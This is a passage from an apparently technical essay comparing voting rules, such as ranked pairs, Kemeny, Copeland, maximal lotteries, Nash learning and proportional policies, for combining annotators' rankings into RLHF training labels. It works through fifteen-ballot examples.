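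The Minnesota Supreme Court struck down Duluth's version in 1915. In *Brown v. Smallwood*, Dibell (1915) wrote that a voter who marks lower choices "may harm his choice, but cannot help him". The case arose from an election for municipal judge with four candidates. According to *State ex rel. Windom*, a related case, William Windom led on first choices, but W. H. Smallwood had the highest total once officials added all the other choices. The 12,313 voters made 18,860 marks, about 1.5 each, although each could have made four. The court ruled on whether the state constitution allowed the system, and expressly left aside whether it was a good one.

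On the fifteen ballots, a single annotator could change the winner by withholding a second choice. If one of the four who rank C first and B second leaves B off, B falls to nine votes and ties with C. C then wins under Grand Junction's tie-break, with seven first places to B's three.

Withholding can also backfire. Three annotators rank the responses ABCD. If all three leave B off their rankings to help A, B drops to seven votes and C wins with nine, ahead of A with eight. The winner is then their third choice instead of their second.

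Requiring complete ballots doesn't remove the temptation. The annotator who wants C to win can rank the responses CDBA, which moves a vote from B to D, where it doesn't hurt C. FairVote notes that a compulsory second choice would have given voters the same incentive to name someone with no chance of winning. Oklahoma made lower choices compulsory, and its supreme court struck down the law because it made them compulsory.

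Paid annotators have much less reason to do any of this. A voter in Cleveland wanted a particular person to become mayor, whereas a contractor ranking four answers usually gets the same pay whichever one wins, and may not know how the developer will combine the ballots. Not all short ballots are tactical, either. Even under instant runoff, where a lower choice can't defeat a higher one, about 32% of voters mark only one candidate, apparently more for convenience than as a tactic.

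As with the Borda count, the incentive returns when members of the public supply the labels. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) predicts that contributors who understand the aggregation rule will be able to influence results through how they label and which comparisons they supply. This prediction is based on theory rather than observation of real annotators, but the elections give it some support, because voters in Alabama and Cleveland stopped marking second choices without needing to study voting theory.

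Carelessness is probably a bigger worry with paid annotators. Someone in a hurry may pick the best response carefully, identify the worst, and order the rest arbitrarily. The result of the rank-by-rank count would then depend on the least reliable part of the ballot. B leads C by only one vote, and seven of B's ten votes are second places.

### Turning the count into training labels

A reward model needs labels from many prompts, but each count produces a winner for only one. No developer appears to have published a language model trained on preference labels counted rank by rank, so the three conversions below are hypothetical.

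Even the most closely related papers do not count rank by rank to combine human preference labels. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) matches training losses to voting rules, including the Borda count and several rules based on head-to-head majorities, but none that counts rank by rank. *A novel active learning framework for classification* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2018) uses a version of the count to decide which unlabelled examples a person should label next. Its "voters" are numerical criteria, each of which ranks the examples and carries a weight. An example wins when criteria with more than half the total weight have placed it high enough. The algorithm then sets that example aside and continues the count to find the next one.

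*OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), which presents an open dataset of conversations with human rankings, merges several people's rankings with a ranked-voting method and trains preference models on the result. The method relies on how many people prefer one response to another, so it belongs with the head-to-head rules.

The available data may explain part of the gap. Typical RLHF datasets contain pairwise comparisons instead of complete rankings, as *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out, so a developer would first have to collect rankings or find a dataset that kept them.

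Given complete ballots, she could convert the count in any of these ways.

| Conversion | Result on the fifteen ballots | Differences it erases |
|---|---|---|
| Winner against the rest | B over A, B over C, B over D | Between A, C and D |
| Majority-supported set against the rest | A over D, B over D, C over D | Between A, B and C |
| Depth of majority as a score | A 2, B 2, C 2, D 4 (lower is better) | Between responses that reach a majority at the same rank |

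Pairwise fitting starts from all 90 comparisons in the profile, so it takes into account that C beats D 15–0 while B beats D only 10–5. The first two conversions reduce those comparisons to three labels that look equally certain.

**Winner against the rest** is the easiest to use with existing software, because its output looks like ordinary preference data. It also distorts the ballots most. Nine of the fifteen annotators prefer C to B and eight prefer A to B, yet the reward model's only labels for these pairs are "B over C" and "B over A". The conversion also treats A as no better than D, although eight annotators put A in their top two and three put D there. Because B never loses, the developer would also need a penalty on large scores.

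**The majority-supported set** comes closer to the idea that several responses are acceptable. It includes every response that has a majority when the count stops, here A, B and C, and ranks each above D. Most annotators agree with each of these three labels (12–3, 10–5 and 15–0), although other profiles could produce labels that a majority rejects. The labels don't rank A, B and C against each other. If the reward model gives them equal scores, reinforcement learning leaves their relative frequencies as they were in the starting model, so a model that seldom asks clarifying questions would still seldom ask them.

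This conversion is weak because the size of the set depends on when the count stops. Suppose one of the two annotators who rank the responses ACDB swaps A and C. C now has eight first places and wins in the first round. The set shrinks to C alone, and the training data treat A and B the same as D. Two widely supported responses have become negative examples because one annotator changed their mind about which of two good responses was better. A developer could prevent this by always counting the top two places, even if a response already has a majority of first places, but she would then be using a fixed cut-off instead of counting rank by rank.

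Depth of majority gives each response a number, which a reward model can learn to predict directly. Three of the four responses tie at 2, but the developer can separate them by the size of their majorities. For example, she can subtract the depth from the number of responses and add the share of annotators who place the response at that depth or higher. This gives B 2.67, C 2.60, A 2.53 and D 1.00. The share is always above one half and never above 1, so a response that reaches a majority earlier scores higher than one that reaches it later.

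This score preserves the order of the count, but the gaps between the numbers are arbitrary. Suppose the starting model gives all four responses equally often and training multiplies each one's probability by a factor proportional to exp(10 × score). The trained model then gives B about 56% of the time, C 29% and A 15%. Doubling every score would change these figures to 75%, 20% and 5%, and the ballots give the developer no reason to prefer either scale. She can shift the frequencies that Bradley–Terry scores produce in the same way, by training harder or more gently. But unlike the gaps in a depth score, which don't estimate anything, the gaps in Bradley–Terry scores at least estimate how often annotators prefer one response to another.

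## Following head-to-head majorities

On the fifteen ballots, fitting one score puts C first and counting rank by rank picks B. Yet eight annotators prefer A to C, and eight prefer A to B. If a developer chose B or C, a majority of the annotators would want to switch to A, and no majority would then want to switch away from it. This is the main argument for choosing the Condorcet winner when there is one.

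The choice also depends less on which other responses are included. Without D, A and C would tie on Borda scores, but A would still beat C. Removing a losing response never displaces a Condorcet winner, and adding a response does so only if the new response beats or ties with the winner head to head.

A developer who follows majorities needs only the table of pairwise results, so her annotators don't have to rank every response. But she needs several annotators on each pair and a plan for majority cycles.

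### Ranked pairs and OpenAssistant's merged rankings

OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, had to combine rankings of this kind. Its volunteers wrote replies to one another's prompts and ranked the replies, and the project collected three rankings for each set. *OpenAssistant Conversations* explains that individual preferences varied too much for the project to rely on any one person's ranking. It merged the rankings with a method called ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman described in 1987:

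1. For each pair of replies, count how many annotators prefer each one.
2. List the majority preferences from strongest to weakest.
3. Go down the list and lock in each preference, skipping any that would close a cycle with those already locked.
4. Put first the reply that no locked preference places below another. Remove it and repeat until none are left.

Suppose two annotators rank three replies PQR and a third ranks them QPR. All three prefer P to R and Q to R, so the method locks those preferences first. It then locks P over Q, which has two votes, so the merged ranking is PQR.

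The same steps work on both of the fifteen-ballot profiles.

| Step | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C over D, 15–0 | Y over Z, 11–4 |
| 2 | A over D, 12–3 | X over Y, 10–5 |
| 3 | B over D, 10–5 | Z over X, 9–6 (skipped) |
| 4 | C over B, 9–6 | |
| 5 | A over B, 8–7 | |
| 6 | A over C, 8–7 | |
| **Merged ranking** | **A, C, B, D** | **X, Y, Z** |

The first profile has no cycle, so the method locks every majority and ranks A first. In the second, the method has already locked X over Y and Y over Z, which places X above Z. Locking Z over X would complete a cycle, so the method skips it, although nine of the fifteen annotators prefer Z to X. Any ranking must contradict at least one majority in a cycle, and ranked pairs contradicts the weakest.

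With only three annotators, the size of the majorities can't settle a cycle among three replies. If all three annotators prefer P to Q, then any majority that prefers Q to R also prefers P to R, so there is no cycle. A cycle is therefore possible only if every majority in it is 2–1, and the result then depends on which of these equal preferences the method takes first. OpenAssistant's published description doesn't give a rule for choosing the order. The problem may seldom have come up, because the project's listed settings, which changed over time, allow at most two replies to a message, and with two replies ranked pairs is an ordinary majority vote.

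The project then trained its reward model on the merged ranking as if one person had supplied it. It split the ranking into pairs and applied the usual logistic loss, with an optional term to stop the scores from drifting too far apart. On the first profile, this would produce six labels of equal weight, so the sizes of the majorities, which the ranked pairs method uses to resolve cycles, would not affect training.

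Models trained with this reward model beat the project's supervised models on some benchmarks but not others. The paper suggests this may be because people wrote the ranked replies, whereas OpenAI had collected rankings of its own model's responses. The paper doesn't compare ranked pairs with any other way of merging rankings. Outside researchers can't easily do so either, because the released dataset gives each reply's merged rank but not the separate rankings used to produce it.

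### Copeland's rule and Kemeny's rule

*Copeland's rule* counts how many head-to-head contests each response wins. On the first profile, A wins three, C two, B one and D none, which gives the same order as ranked pairs. On the second profile, each response wins one contest, so all three tie. The developer would need to break the tie with another rule or a lottery.

*Kemeny's rule* picks, out of all possible rankings, the one that disagrees with the fewest of the annotators' pairwise preferences. On the second profile, the ranking XYZ disagrees with the five annotators who prefer Y to X, the four who prefer Z to Y and the nine who prefer Z to X, for a total of 18 disagreements.

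| Ranking | Disagreements out of 45 |
|---|---|
| **XYZ** | 18 |
| **YZX** | 20 |
| **ZXY** | 22 |
| **YXZ** | 23 |
| **XZY** | 25 |
| **ZYX** | 27 |

On the first profile, the best ranking is again ACBD, with 28 disagreements out of 90, followed by CABD with 29. Four responses can be ranked in 24 ways and nine in 362,880. A computer can still check that many rankings, but the number soon becomes unmanageable with more responses.

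Kemeny and ranked pairs agree on both profiles, but they can differ with four or more responses. Suppose a developer can remove two cycles by reversing either one majority with a margin of five votes or two majorities with margins of three votes each. Kemeny reverses the five-vote majority, because that adds five disagreements instead of six. Ranked pairs may keep the five-vote majority and skip the two smaller ones.

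Kemeny's rule also has a statistical justification. Suppose there is a correct ranking, and each comparison independently matches it with the same probability p, which is above one half. The probability of the observed labels is then p raised to the number of agreements, times 1 − p raised to the number of disagreements. Kemeny's rule maximizes this probability because it picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements.

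Like Bradley–Terry, this approach treats disagreement as error, but it assumes that errors are equally likely on every pair, however far apart the two responses are. That assumption fits the fifteen ballots badly, since nobody prefers D to C while the annotators split almost evenly on A and C. Even under that assumption, the case for A is weak. The ranking ACBD agrees with 69% of the comparisons, and with p set to 69%, the ballots are only about 2.2 times as probable under ACBD as under CABD.

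### Training on majority labels

The simplest way to use majorities in a reward model is to replace each split vote with the majority's label. If eight labels favor A over C and seven favor C over A, the developer keeps a single "A over C". Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems do this, treating the split as noise. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that fitting Bradley–Terry scores to such labels ranks responses by Copeland's rule.

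The proof is the same as the one linking standard training to the Borda count, except that each pair has one vote instead of fifteen. A response's Borda score is then the number of contests it wins, so the fitted scores follow Copeland's order. The proof holds only if each pair has exactly one vote in total, so a tied pair should count as half a vote in each direction.

On the first profile, however, A wins every contest, so its score grows without limit and the other gaps widen too. The same happens whenever there is a Condorcet winner, because no majority label counts against it. Without a limit on the scores, the proof therefore doesn't cover the profiles where following majorities is most appealing.

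A small penalty on squared scores solves this, as it does for the standard fit, but the gaps between scores then depend on the penalty the developer chooses. If she adds 0.05 times the sum of the squared scores to the loss, A gets 2.29, C 0.71, B −0.71 and D −2.29. The model then predicts that 83% of annotators prefer A to C, when the true figure is 53%. With a penalty one-tenth as large, it predicts 96%.

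If the starting model gives all four responses equally often and β = 1, a model trained on the scores from the larger penalty gives A 79% of the time and C 16%. A model trained on the scores from the standard fit gives C 40% of the time and A 32%. Majority labels therefore change the most frequent response from C to A and make the policy much more one-sided.

On the second profile, the three majority labels form a cycle, so the best scores are finite and equal. The standard fit instead ties X and Y and puts Z below them, because Z has 13 Borda points and the others have 16 each. Once the developer reduces the votes to majority labels, it is impossible to tell from the labels that Z's win over X was the weakest of the three.

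### When standard training already follows majorities

Standard training can fail to pick a Condorcet winner, but Xiao and colleagues argue that this seldom matters with the labels developers usually collect. They assume that exactly one annotator compares each pair of responses, though different annotators may handle different pairs and the labels may form cycles. Each pair's only label is therefore its majority label, so standard training is identical to training on majority labels. If one response wins all its comparisons, training gives it the highest score. If all the labels fit one ranking, training recovers that ranking.

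They offer this as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice. The theorem is correct as long as the scores are limited, but a "majority" here is one person. Suppose the developer picks one of the fifteen annotators at random for each pair, independently. A wins all three of its comparisons only 23% of the time, while C does so 28% of the time, although C isn't the Condorcet winner of the full profile. A response's expected number of wins is its Borda score divided by fifteen, so C, which has the highest Borda score, also wins the most comparisons on average.

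If one annotator ranks all the responses to a prompt, the theorem guarantees only that training reproduces that annotator's ranking. This is much weaker than guaranteeing agreement with the majority of a population, and it doesn't show that the trained models are good because they respect majorities.

Some standard guarantees also fail when each pair has one label. Suppose the labels are X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. The three responses get equal scores, even though every label that compares X with Y favors X.

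When several people have compared each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend the majority-label objective:

minimise −[sum over pairs where a majority prefers i to j of log σ(s(i) − s(j))].

They prove that, given complete rankings, this method ranks a Condorcet winner first and reproduces all the majority preferences whenever they fit a single ranking. It also puts first any response that more than half the annotators rank first. It respects unanimous preferences because, if everyone prefers C to D, then C beats D and every response that D beats, so C wins more contests.

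The paper acknowledges that a second annotator on every comparison would double the labelling bill. It describes the present agreement between RLHF and majorities as largely incidental, because it results from developers economising on labels. A developer who starts collecting several labels per pair and changes nothing else would move from Copeland's rule to the Borda count.

### Loss functions for Copeland and Kemeny

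Another approach leaves the individual labels alone and changes how training penalises mistakes. An and colleagues propose two such losses. For each label, let Δ be the first response's score minus the second's, and let y be 1 if the annotator prefers the first response and −1 if they prefer the second. The losses are

soft Kemeny = σ(−yΔ/τ)

soft Copeland = −y × tanh[b × (σ(Δ/τ) − ½)] + (λ/2) × Δ²

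The developer chooses three positive constants, τ, b and λ. A smaller τ makes both losses change more abruptly around Δ = 0, and a larger b makes the soft Copeland loss level off sooner. The λ term stops the scores from growing without limit.

The soft Kemeny loss is close to 0 when the scores clearly agree with a label and close to 1 when they clearly disagree. It never exceeds 1, whereas the logistic loss keeps rising as a wrong prediction becomes more confident, so that one large error can outweigh several small ones. As τ approaches zero, the total soft Kemeny loss becomes the number of disagreements. On the first profile, that number is 28 for ACBD and 29 for CABD.

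An and colleagues prove that if the scores exactly minimise the loss at each value of τ, then any scores they approach as τ shrinks give a Kemeny ranking, or the best ranking the reward model can represent. On the first profile, this result again requires a limit on the scores, because widening every gap between scores in the order ACBD always lowers the loss.

The theorem doesn't cover whether training finds the minimum, and it may not. The slope of the soft Kemeny loss is proportional to σ(Δ/τ) × (1 − σ(Δ/τ)), which is close to zero when the gap Δ is large in either direction. With τ = 0.1, if the reward model scores two responses in the wrong order by a gap of 1, their label has about 1/5,500 as much influence on training as it would if the scores were tied. If the reward model gets a pair badly wrong early on, training may never correct it.

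For the soft Copeland loss, the paper proves that the best score gap for a single pair favours the response the majority prefers. It also proves that, for fixed scores, the tanh term averaged over a response's rivals approaches that response's wins minus its losses as the constants become extreme. These wins and losses are counted from the reward model's scores, not the annotators' votes. Neither result shows that minimising the loss over several responses gives Copeland's order.

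The soft Copeland loss can give a different ranking from Copeland's rule. When the loss is very sharp and λ is negligible, each label contributes −1 if the scores agree with it and 1 if they don't. Minimising the total then means minimising disagreements, which is Kemeny's rule. On the second profile, the soft Copeland loss would rank the responses XYZ, whereas Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie. With a large λ, the gaps between scores stay so small that tanh is almost a straight line, and if annotators compare all pairs equally often, the responses are ranked in Borda order.

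An and colleagues tested the losses on synthetic preferences among five, seven or nine alternatives. Each alternative had its own freely adjustable score, so the experiments involved no text or neural network. Some preferences followed a clear order, while others contained near-ties or cycles. A separate experiment mixed several hidden groups with different tastes.

The standard loss often failed to pick the Copeland winner in the cyclic and near-tie cases, and the Condorcet winner when the hidden groups disagreed. Soft Copeland picked the Copeland winner when the majorities were stable but was erratic near ties. Soft Kemeny always picked the Condorcet winner in the hidden-group experiment and came closest to the Kemeny ranking.

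Copeland and Kemeny both pick the Condorcet winner when there is one, so Soft Copeland's success with stable majorities doesn't show which rule it follows. The standard loss stayed far from the Kemeny ranking even when preferences followed a clear order. This is puzzling because Borda, Copeland and Kemeny should all give the same order if the chance of preferring one alternative rises with its advantage in value. Sampling error or incomplete optimisation may therefore explain part of the standard loss's poor performance.

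### Narrow majorities

The main objection to following majorities is that A's 8–7 win over C can count as much as C's 15–0 win over D. Suppose one of the two annotators who rank the responses ACDB swaps A and C, perhaps by mistake. C then beats A 8–7 and becomes the Condorcet winner. With majority labels and the larger penalty above, A's share of the trained model's responses falls from 79% to 16%, compared with a fall from 32% to 29% under the standard fit.

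People are inconsistent enough for this to matter in practice. If all fifteen annotators judged again and repeated each choice 68% of the time, the rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, A would keep its majority over C about 54% of the time, while C would keep its majority over D about 93% of the time. People are probably more consistent when one response is clearly worse, which would make the difference larger.

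Ranked pairs and Kemeny take margins into account, but only when majorities conflict. On the second profile, both rules override the 9–6 majority and keep the larger majorities. The first profile has no cycle, so both rules put A first however narrow its wins are, and they switch to C after the swap. Every rule that always picks the Condorcet winner must do the same.

Using margins to resolve cycles also lets annotators manipulate the result. Three annotators rank the responses CDAB. If two of them report CDBA instead, B beats A by 9–6, creating a cycle in which A beats C, C beats B and B beats A. A's 8–7 win over C is now the narrowest in the cycle, so ranked pairs and Kemeny both disregard it and put C first. The two annotators get their favorite by moving A to last place, though they need to know roughly how everyone else is voting.

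A developer who doesn't trust one-vote majorities could treat them as ties, giving half a win to each side. On the first profile, A's wins over B and C become ties. Copeland's rule then gives C 2.5 wins, A 2, B 1.5 and D none, the same order as the Borda count.

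## Keeping several responses instead of choosing one

A language model answers similar requests many thousands of times and doesn't have to answer them all the same way, so a developer can aim for a particular mix of responses instead of a single best one, such as half free verse and half sonnets for poem requests. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained model as a probabilistic social choice function, a rule that takes people's preferences and returns a probability for each candidate response.

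They argue for this with an example in which the annotators' majority preferences among three colours form a symmetrical cycle. The standard method should score all three equally, but randomness in training would probably leave one slightly ahead, and further training would then make that colour the model's usual answer. A model that gave each colour a third of the time would represent the annotators better.

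In less symmetrical cases, the developer has to decide how often the model should give each response. She can derive the probabilities from head-to-head majorities or from the number of annotators who favour each response, and the two approaches often give very different results.

### Maximal lotteries

Imagine a game in which two players each choose a response without seeing the other's choice. A player's payoff is the number of annotators who prefer her response to her opponent's, minus the number who prefer the opponent's. One player's gain is the other's loss, so this is a zero-sum game.

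On the second profile, X beats Y by five votes, Y beats Z by seven, and Z beats X by three. A player who always chooses the same response will lose to an opponent who notices and switches to the one that beats it. A *maximal lottery* avoids this by choosing at random, with probabilities set so that its average margin against any response, or any mixture of responses, is never below zero.

For the second profile, the maximal lottery gives X with probability 7/15, Y with 3/15 and Z with 5/15.

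| Rival response | Average margin of the lottery over the rival |
|---|---|
| **X** | (3/15 × −5) + (5/15 × 3) = 0 |
| **Y** | (7/15 × 5) + (5/15 × −7) = 0 |
| **Z** | (7/15 × −3) + (3/15 × 7) = 0 |

A rival mixture can't do better, because its result is an average of these three. A rival that always gave X would beat equal probabilities by an average of two-thirds of a vote.

In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. X gets the most because Y beats Z by seven, the largest margin. If some annotators move X above Y and change nothing else, X's margin over Y grows, which raises Z's probability and lowers X's. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists maximal lotteries as failing monotonicity, the condition that moving a response up never reduces its probability. The Borda count satisfies this condition.

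Halpern and colleagues trace maximal lotteries to Germain Kreweras and credit Peter Fishburn with developing them systematically. Linear programming can find a maximal lottery quickly, using only the table of pairwise results. Adding an exact copy of a response doesn't change the other responses' probabilities, but adding a near-duplicate can.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Calculating a lottery for every prompt would require votes on every response the model might write. *Nash learning from human feedback*, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, applies the same idea to whole policies:

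1. Train a preference model that takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first.
2. Define the contest between two policies by drawing one response from each and asking the preference model which would win.
3. Look for the policy whose worst result against any other policy is as good as possible.

P(π over π′) is the probability that people prefer a response from policy π to one from policy π′. The method searches for the π that maximises the minimum of P(π over π′) over all π′. No policy can guarantee a probability above one half, because π′ could be the same policy as π.

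Unlike a reward model, the preference model compares two responses directly and doesn't have to give either one a score. It can therefore predict that most people prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. For one prompt with a fixed list of responses, the probability that one response beats another is one half plus its margin over the other divided by twice the number of annotators. The game between policies therefore has the same solution as the game on margins. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use this connection to argue for Nash learning as a replacement for RLHF.

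Developers can't list every possible response in open-ended text, so they approximate the solution through self-play, training the policy against responses from its earlier versions. As in RLHF, they also add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Halpern and colleagues note that the game with this penalty has exactly one equilibrium.

### How often majorities form cycles

Nash learning is most useful when majority preferences form cycles. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, if no pair is tied, some set of scores agrees with every majority preference if and only if there is no cycle. In a cycle, as in the second profile, each response would need a higher score than the next, and the last a higher score than the first, which is impossible. Without a cycle, the majority preferences put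 the responses in a consistent order, and any scores that decrease down that order will work.

This result applies to any scores, not only those from the Bradley–Terry model. Even when the right scores exist, standard training may not find them. The first profile has no cycle, and scores in the order A, C, B, D would match every majority, but the standard fit puts C first.

To check for cycles, we only need to look at groups of three responses. Suppose a longer cycle starts with X beating Y and Y beating Z. If Z beats X, those three form a cycle. If X beats Z, we can drop Y to get a shorter cycle, and repeat until we find a cycle of three.

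For three responses, Liu and colleagues randomly drew the share of annotators holding each of the six possible rankings and found a cycle in about 6% of cases. They also prove that, with a fixed panel of at least three annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This holds if every ranking is equally likely. It also holds if annotators draw their rankings independently from a model with the same formula as Plackett–Luce, provided the responses' strengths stay within fixed limits.

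Under the same assumptions, a Condorcet winner becomes rare. With n responses and m annotators, its probability shrinks roughly in proportion to

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. For three annotators the exponent is −1/2, and for fifteen it is −7/8. With a large number of responses and fifteen annotators, a tenfold increase in responses therefore makes a Condorcet winner about 7.5 times less likely, ignoring logarithmic factors. The probability still goes to zero if up to six of the fifteen rank the responses in any way they like, provided that the other nine follow the model independently of them.

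In the Plackett–Luce version of these theorems, the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another depends only on the strengths of the two responses, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If the strengths all differ, a large enough population would have no cycle among a given set of responses, and a reward model could represent its preferences perfectly. The cycles come from asking a small panel to judge many responses, some of which are nearly equal in strength. They are a reason to distrust the panel's narrow majorities, but they don't show that the wider population has cyclic preferences.

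Cycles can also come from lasting differences between groups, as they would if the second profile represented three kinds of user. The theorems don't establish how common this is. Liu and colleagues point out that annotators usually rank only a few responses and that developers stop training before the policy reaches the theoretical optimum.

### When one response takes everything

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery gives it probability 1. On the fifteen ballots about the colleague who takes credit, the lottery always gives A, even though A beats B and C by only 8–7 each. The method is meant to keep several responses, but here it keeps only one, and a single vote decides which, as with the other majority rules.

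Likewise, the lottery never produces the sonnet, because eight of the fifteen annotators rank the free verse first. The other seven rank the sonnet first, so they would always get the poem they like least.

Unless some pairs are tied, the lottery gives probability to several responses only when there is a cycle, but a cycle doesn't guarantee that it will. In one example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51 to 53 percent of preferences, so the lottery gives it all the probability. In another, four responses all belong to one cycle, but the lottery gives three of them a probability of one third each and the fourth none. The excluded response beats one of the three by two to one but loses to the other two by the same ratio.

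When no two responses tie, a maximal lottery gives positive probability to either one response or at least three. It can't split its probability between just two, because a majority must prefer one of them to the other. So in the simplest kind of disagreement, where people are divided between two good answers, such as the short and long summaries, the lottery always picks the one the majority prefers.

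In practice, the penalty for leaving the starting model would prevent such an extreme result. Suppose the starting model gives A, B, C and D equally often, and the penalty is 0.1 times the KL divergence (the usual measure of distance) between the trained model and the starting model. Nash learning on the fifteen ballots then produces a model that gives A 41% of the time, C 37%, B 20% and D 1%. If the developer reduces the multiplier to 0.01, A rises to 94%. The variety in the first case depends on the starting model as well as the annotators.

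### Proportional policies

A developer who wants minorities to keep some influence can give each response with a frequency proportional to the number of annotators who rank it first. On the fifteen ballots, C would appear 7/15 of the time, A 5/15 and B 3/15. This is the same as picking an annotator at random for each request and giving that person's favourite, so voting theorists call it a *random dictatorship*.

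Under this rule, changing one ballot moves at most 1/15 of the probability from one response to another, and annotators can't gain by misreporting their favourite. But the developer needs to know how many annotators rank each response first, which a table of pairwise results doesn't always show.

The poem ballots show why. Eight annotators ranked free verse, competent verse, weaker verse, sonnet, and seven ranked sonnet, competent verse, weaker verse, free verse. Now consider fifteen different ballots:

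- Seven annotators rank competent verse, weaker verse, sonnet, free verse.
- Seven rank free verse, sonnet, competent verse, weaker verse.
- One ranks free verse, competent verse, weaker verse, sonnet.

Every head-to-head result is the same as before, but seven annotators now rank the competent verse first and none ranks the sonnet first. A developer who has only the pairwise totals can't tell whether to give the sonnet 7/15 of the time or never.

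Kim and colleagues propose a rule that works within this limit. Anyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to every rival, so the number of annotators who rank it first can't exceed the fewest votes it receives in any head-to-head comparison. For example, only seven annotators prefer C to A, so at most seven can rank C first. The rule makes each response's probability proportional to this upper bound.

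| Response | First places | Upper bound | Maximal lottery | Random dictatorship | Kim and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5 | 8 | 100% | 33% | 38% |
| **B** | 3 | 6 | 0% | 20% | 29% |
| **C** | 7 | 7 | 0% | 47% | 33% |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The bounds add up to 21, six more than the number of annotators. Dividing by 21 instead of 15 guarantees each response at least 15/21, or 71%, of its share of first places. C gets exactly this minimum, while A and B get more than their shares. On the second profile, the bounds of 6, 5 and 4 add up to 15, so they must be the true first-place counts, and the rule matches random dictatorship exactly.

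The paper proves that the rule meets four conditions:

- **Monotonicity**: moving a response up doesn't reduce its probability.
- **Pareto efficiency**: the policy favours a response that everyone prefers to another.
- **Population-proportional alignment**: each response gets at least some positive fraction of its share of first places.
- **Population-bounded manipulability**: a group of annotators with the same favourite can raise its probability only up to a limit that depends on the group's size.

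The Borda count and maximal lotteries both fail the last two, since each can give a large minority's favourite zero probability. On the fifteen ballots, under the limit on manipulation, the seven annotators who rank C first could raise its probability from 33% to at most 47%, however they filled in the rest of their ballots. The limit is looser in general, and a group with a fifth of the annotators might, in the worst case, raise its favourite's probability to 60%.

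The third condition also rules out always choosing the Condorcet winner, because the policy would then never choose the other annotators' favourites. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting, β, that moves the policy between the two aims. It multiplies each response's weight by exp(β × upper bound), where the bound is a share of annotators. On the fifteen ballots, β = 10 raises A's probability from 38% to 61%, and a very large β raises it to almost 100%.

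An experiment compared the new rule with the standard method and Nash learning, using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and 100,000 sampled comparisons in each run. People preferred the films recommended by the standard method and Nash learning to a randomly chosen film about 77% to 78% of the time, but both methods gave zero probability to at least one film that some people had ranked first. With β = 0, the new rule's win rate was 60%, and each film's probability was at least 49% of the share of people who had ranked it first. The average gain from manipulation was 6.1 percentage points under the standard method, 1.2 under Nash learning, and less than 0.1 under the new rule with β = 1.

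The difference in win rates is weaker evidence against a proportional policy than it seems. A film's win rate against a random film is its rescaled Borda score, so a method that picks the Borda winner must score highest on this measure. A proportional policy is designed to give up some of that score.

The evidence from language models is more limited. In a test with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, 1,000 simulated people ranked ten colours. The rule with β = 0 gave every colour at least 9% of its share of first places, while direct preference optimization left at least one colour with almost nothing. Another test used 52,000 ordinary prompts, with GPT-4.1 supplying the comparisons for groups that wanted different styles or levels of expertise. The worst-served style group got 50% of its share under the new rule and 38% under direct preference optimization, but the worst-served expertise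 group got 14% and 13%. The paper treats these results as initial evidence and describes measuring proportionality in free text as an unsolved problem.

### Mixing, asking and personalising

Proportional policies can give users their favourite response less often than a policy that always gives the most popular one. If users have the same preferences as the fifteen annotators and the model doesn't know who is asking, random dictatorship gives a user her favourite 37% of the time, while always giving C does so 47% of the time. When the model gives a single answer, no mixture can beat the most popular response on this measure.

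In the poem example, the proportional policy gives about half of users their favourite poem and the other half their least favourite. Someone who values a reliable, fairly good answer could reasonably prefer a policy that always gives the competent verse.

Mixing is more useful when people ask more than once. Under the proportional policy, a user who asks for two poems has a 72% chance of getting at least one sonnet and a 78% chance of getting at least one free verse poem. If the model always writes free verse, a user who prefers sonnets will never get one, however many times she asks. Halpern and colleagues suggest that sampling from a mixture could be particularly valuable in creative work, because aligned models tend to reuse a small set of high-scoring responses.

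The model could also show several responses at once. This works well for poems and email drafts, which users can compare quickly, but less well for advice, since a list of options may leave the user with the decision she wanted help with. Response C already sets out several options, and eight of the fifteen annotators prefer the single recommendation in response A.

Giving different users different answers can also seem unfair. Two people in the same position might ask about a colleague who takes credit for their work, and one would get a recommendation while the other got a question. If both responses are good, the unfairness seems minor, and always giving the same response is also unfair, because the same users lose out every time. The objection is much stronger when there is one right answer. In the earlier example of two summaries, where each annotator picks the accurate one 60% of the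 time, a proportional policy would give the faulty one about 40% of the time, however many annotators took part. A developer should therefore mix responses only on prompts where she has reason to think the disagreement doesn't come from error.

Proportional rules also protect minority preferences that a developer may not want to protect. Suppose one of the fifteen annotators ranks first a response that tells the user to sabotage her colleague's work, and the other fourteen rank it last. Random dictatorship would give this advice to one user in fifteen, or about 67,000 in every million. Kim and colleagues' rule would give it to about 45,000. A developer can prevent this by removing harmful responses first and dividing the probability among the rest. The proportional guarantee then covers only the remaining responses, so whoever chooses the exclusions decides which minorities it protects.

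Many of these problems disappear if it is clear what the user wants. The first response could be a question about whether she would like a recommendation or a list of options, so that the next response can match her preference. However, five of the fifteen annotators rank the clarifying question last, and a user may not know what she wants until she has seen it.

Personalisation tries to learn which response a user prefers from their earlier choices, but one person supplies too few labels to train a whole reward model. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, analyse two ways to address this. The first uses all users' labels to train a shared description of responses, and uses each user's own labels only to set how much weight each feature gets. The second groups users with similar preferences into clusters and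 trains a reward model for each cluster. Clustering needs less data from each person but ignores differences within a group.

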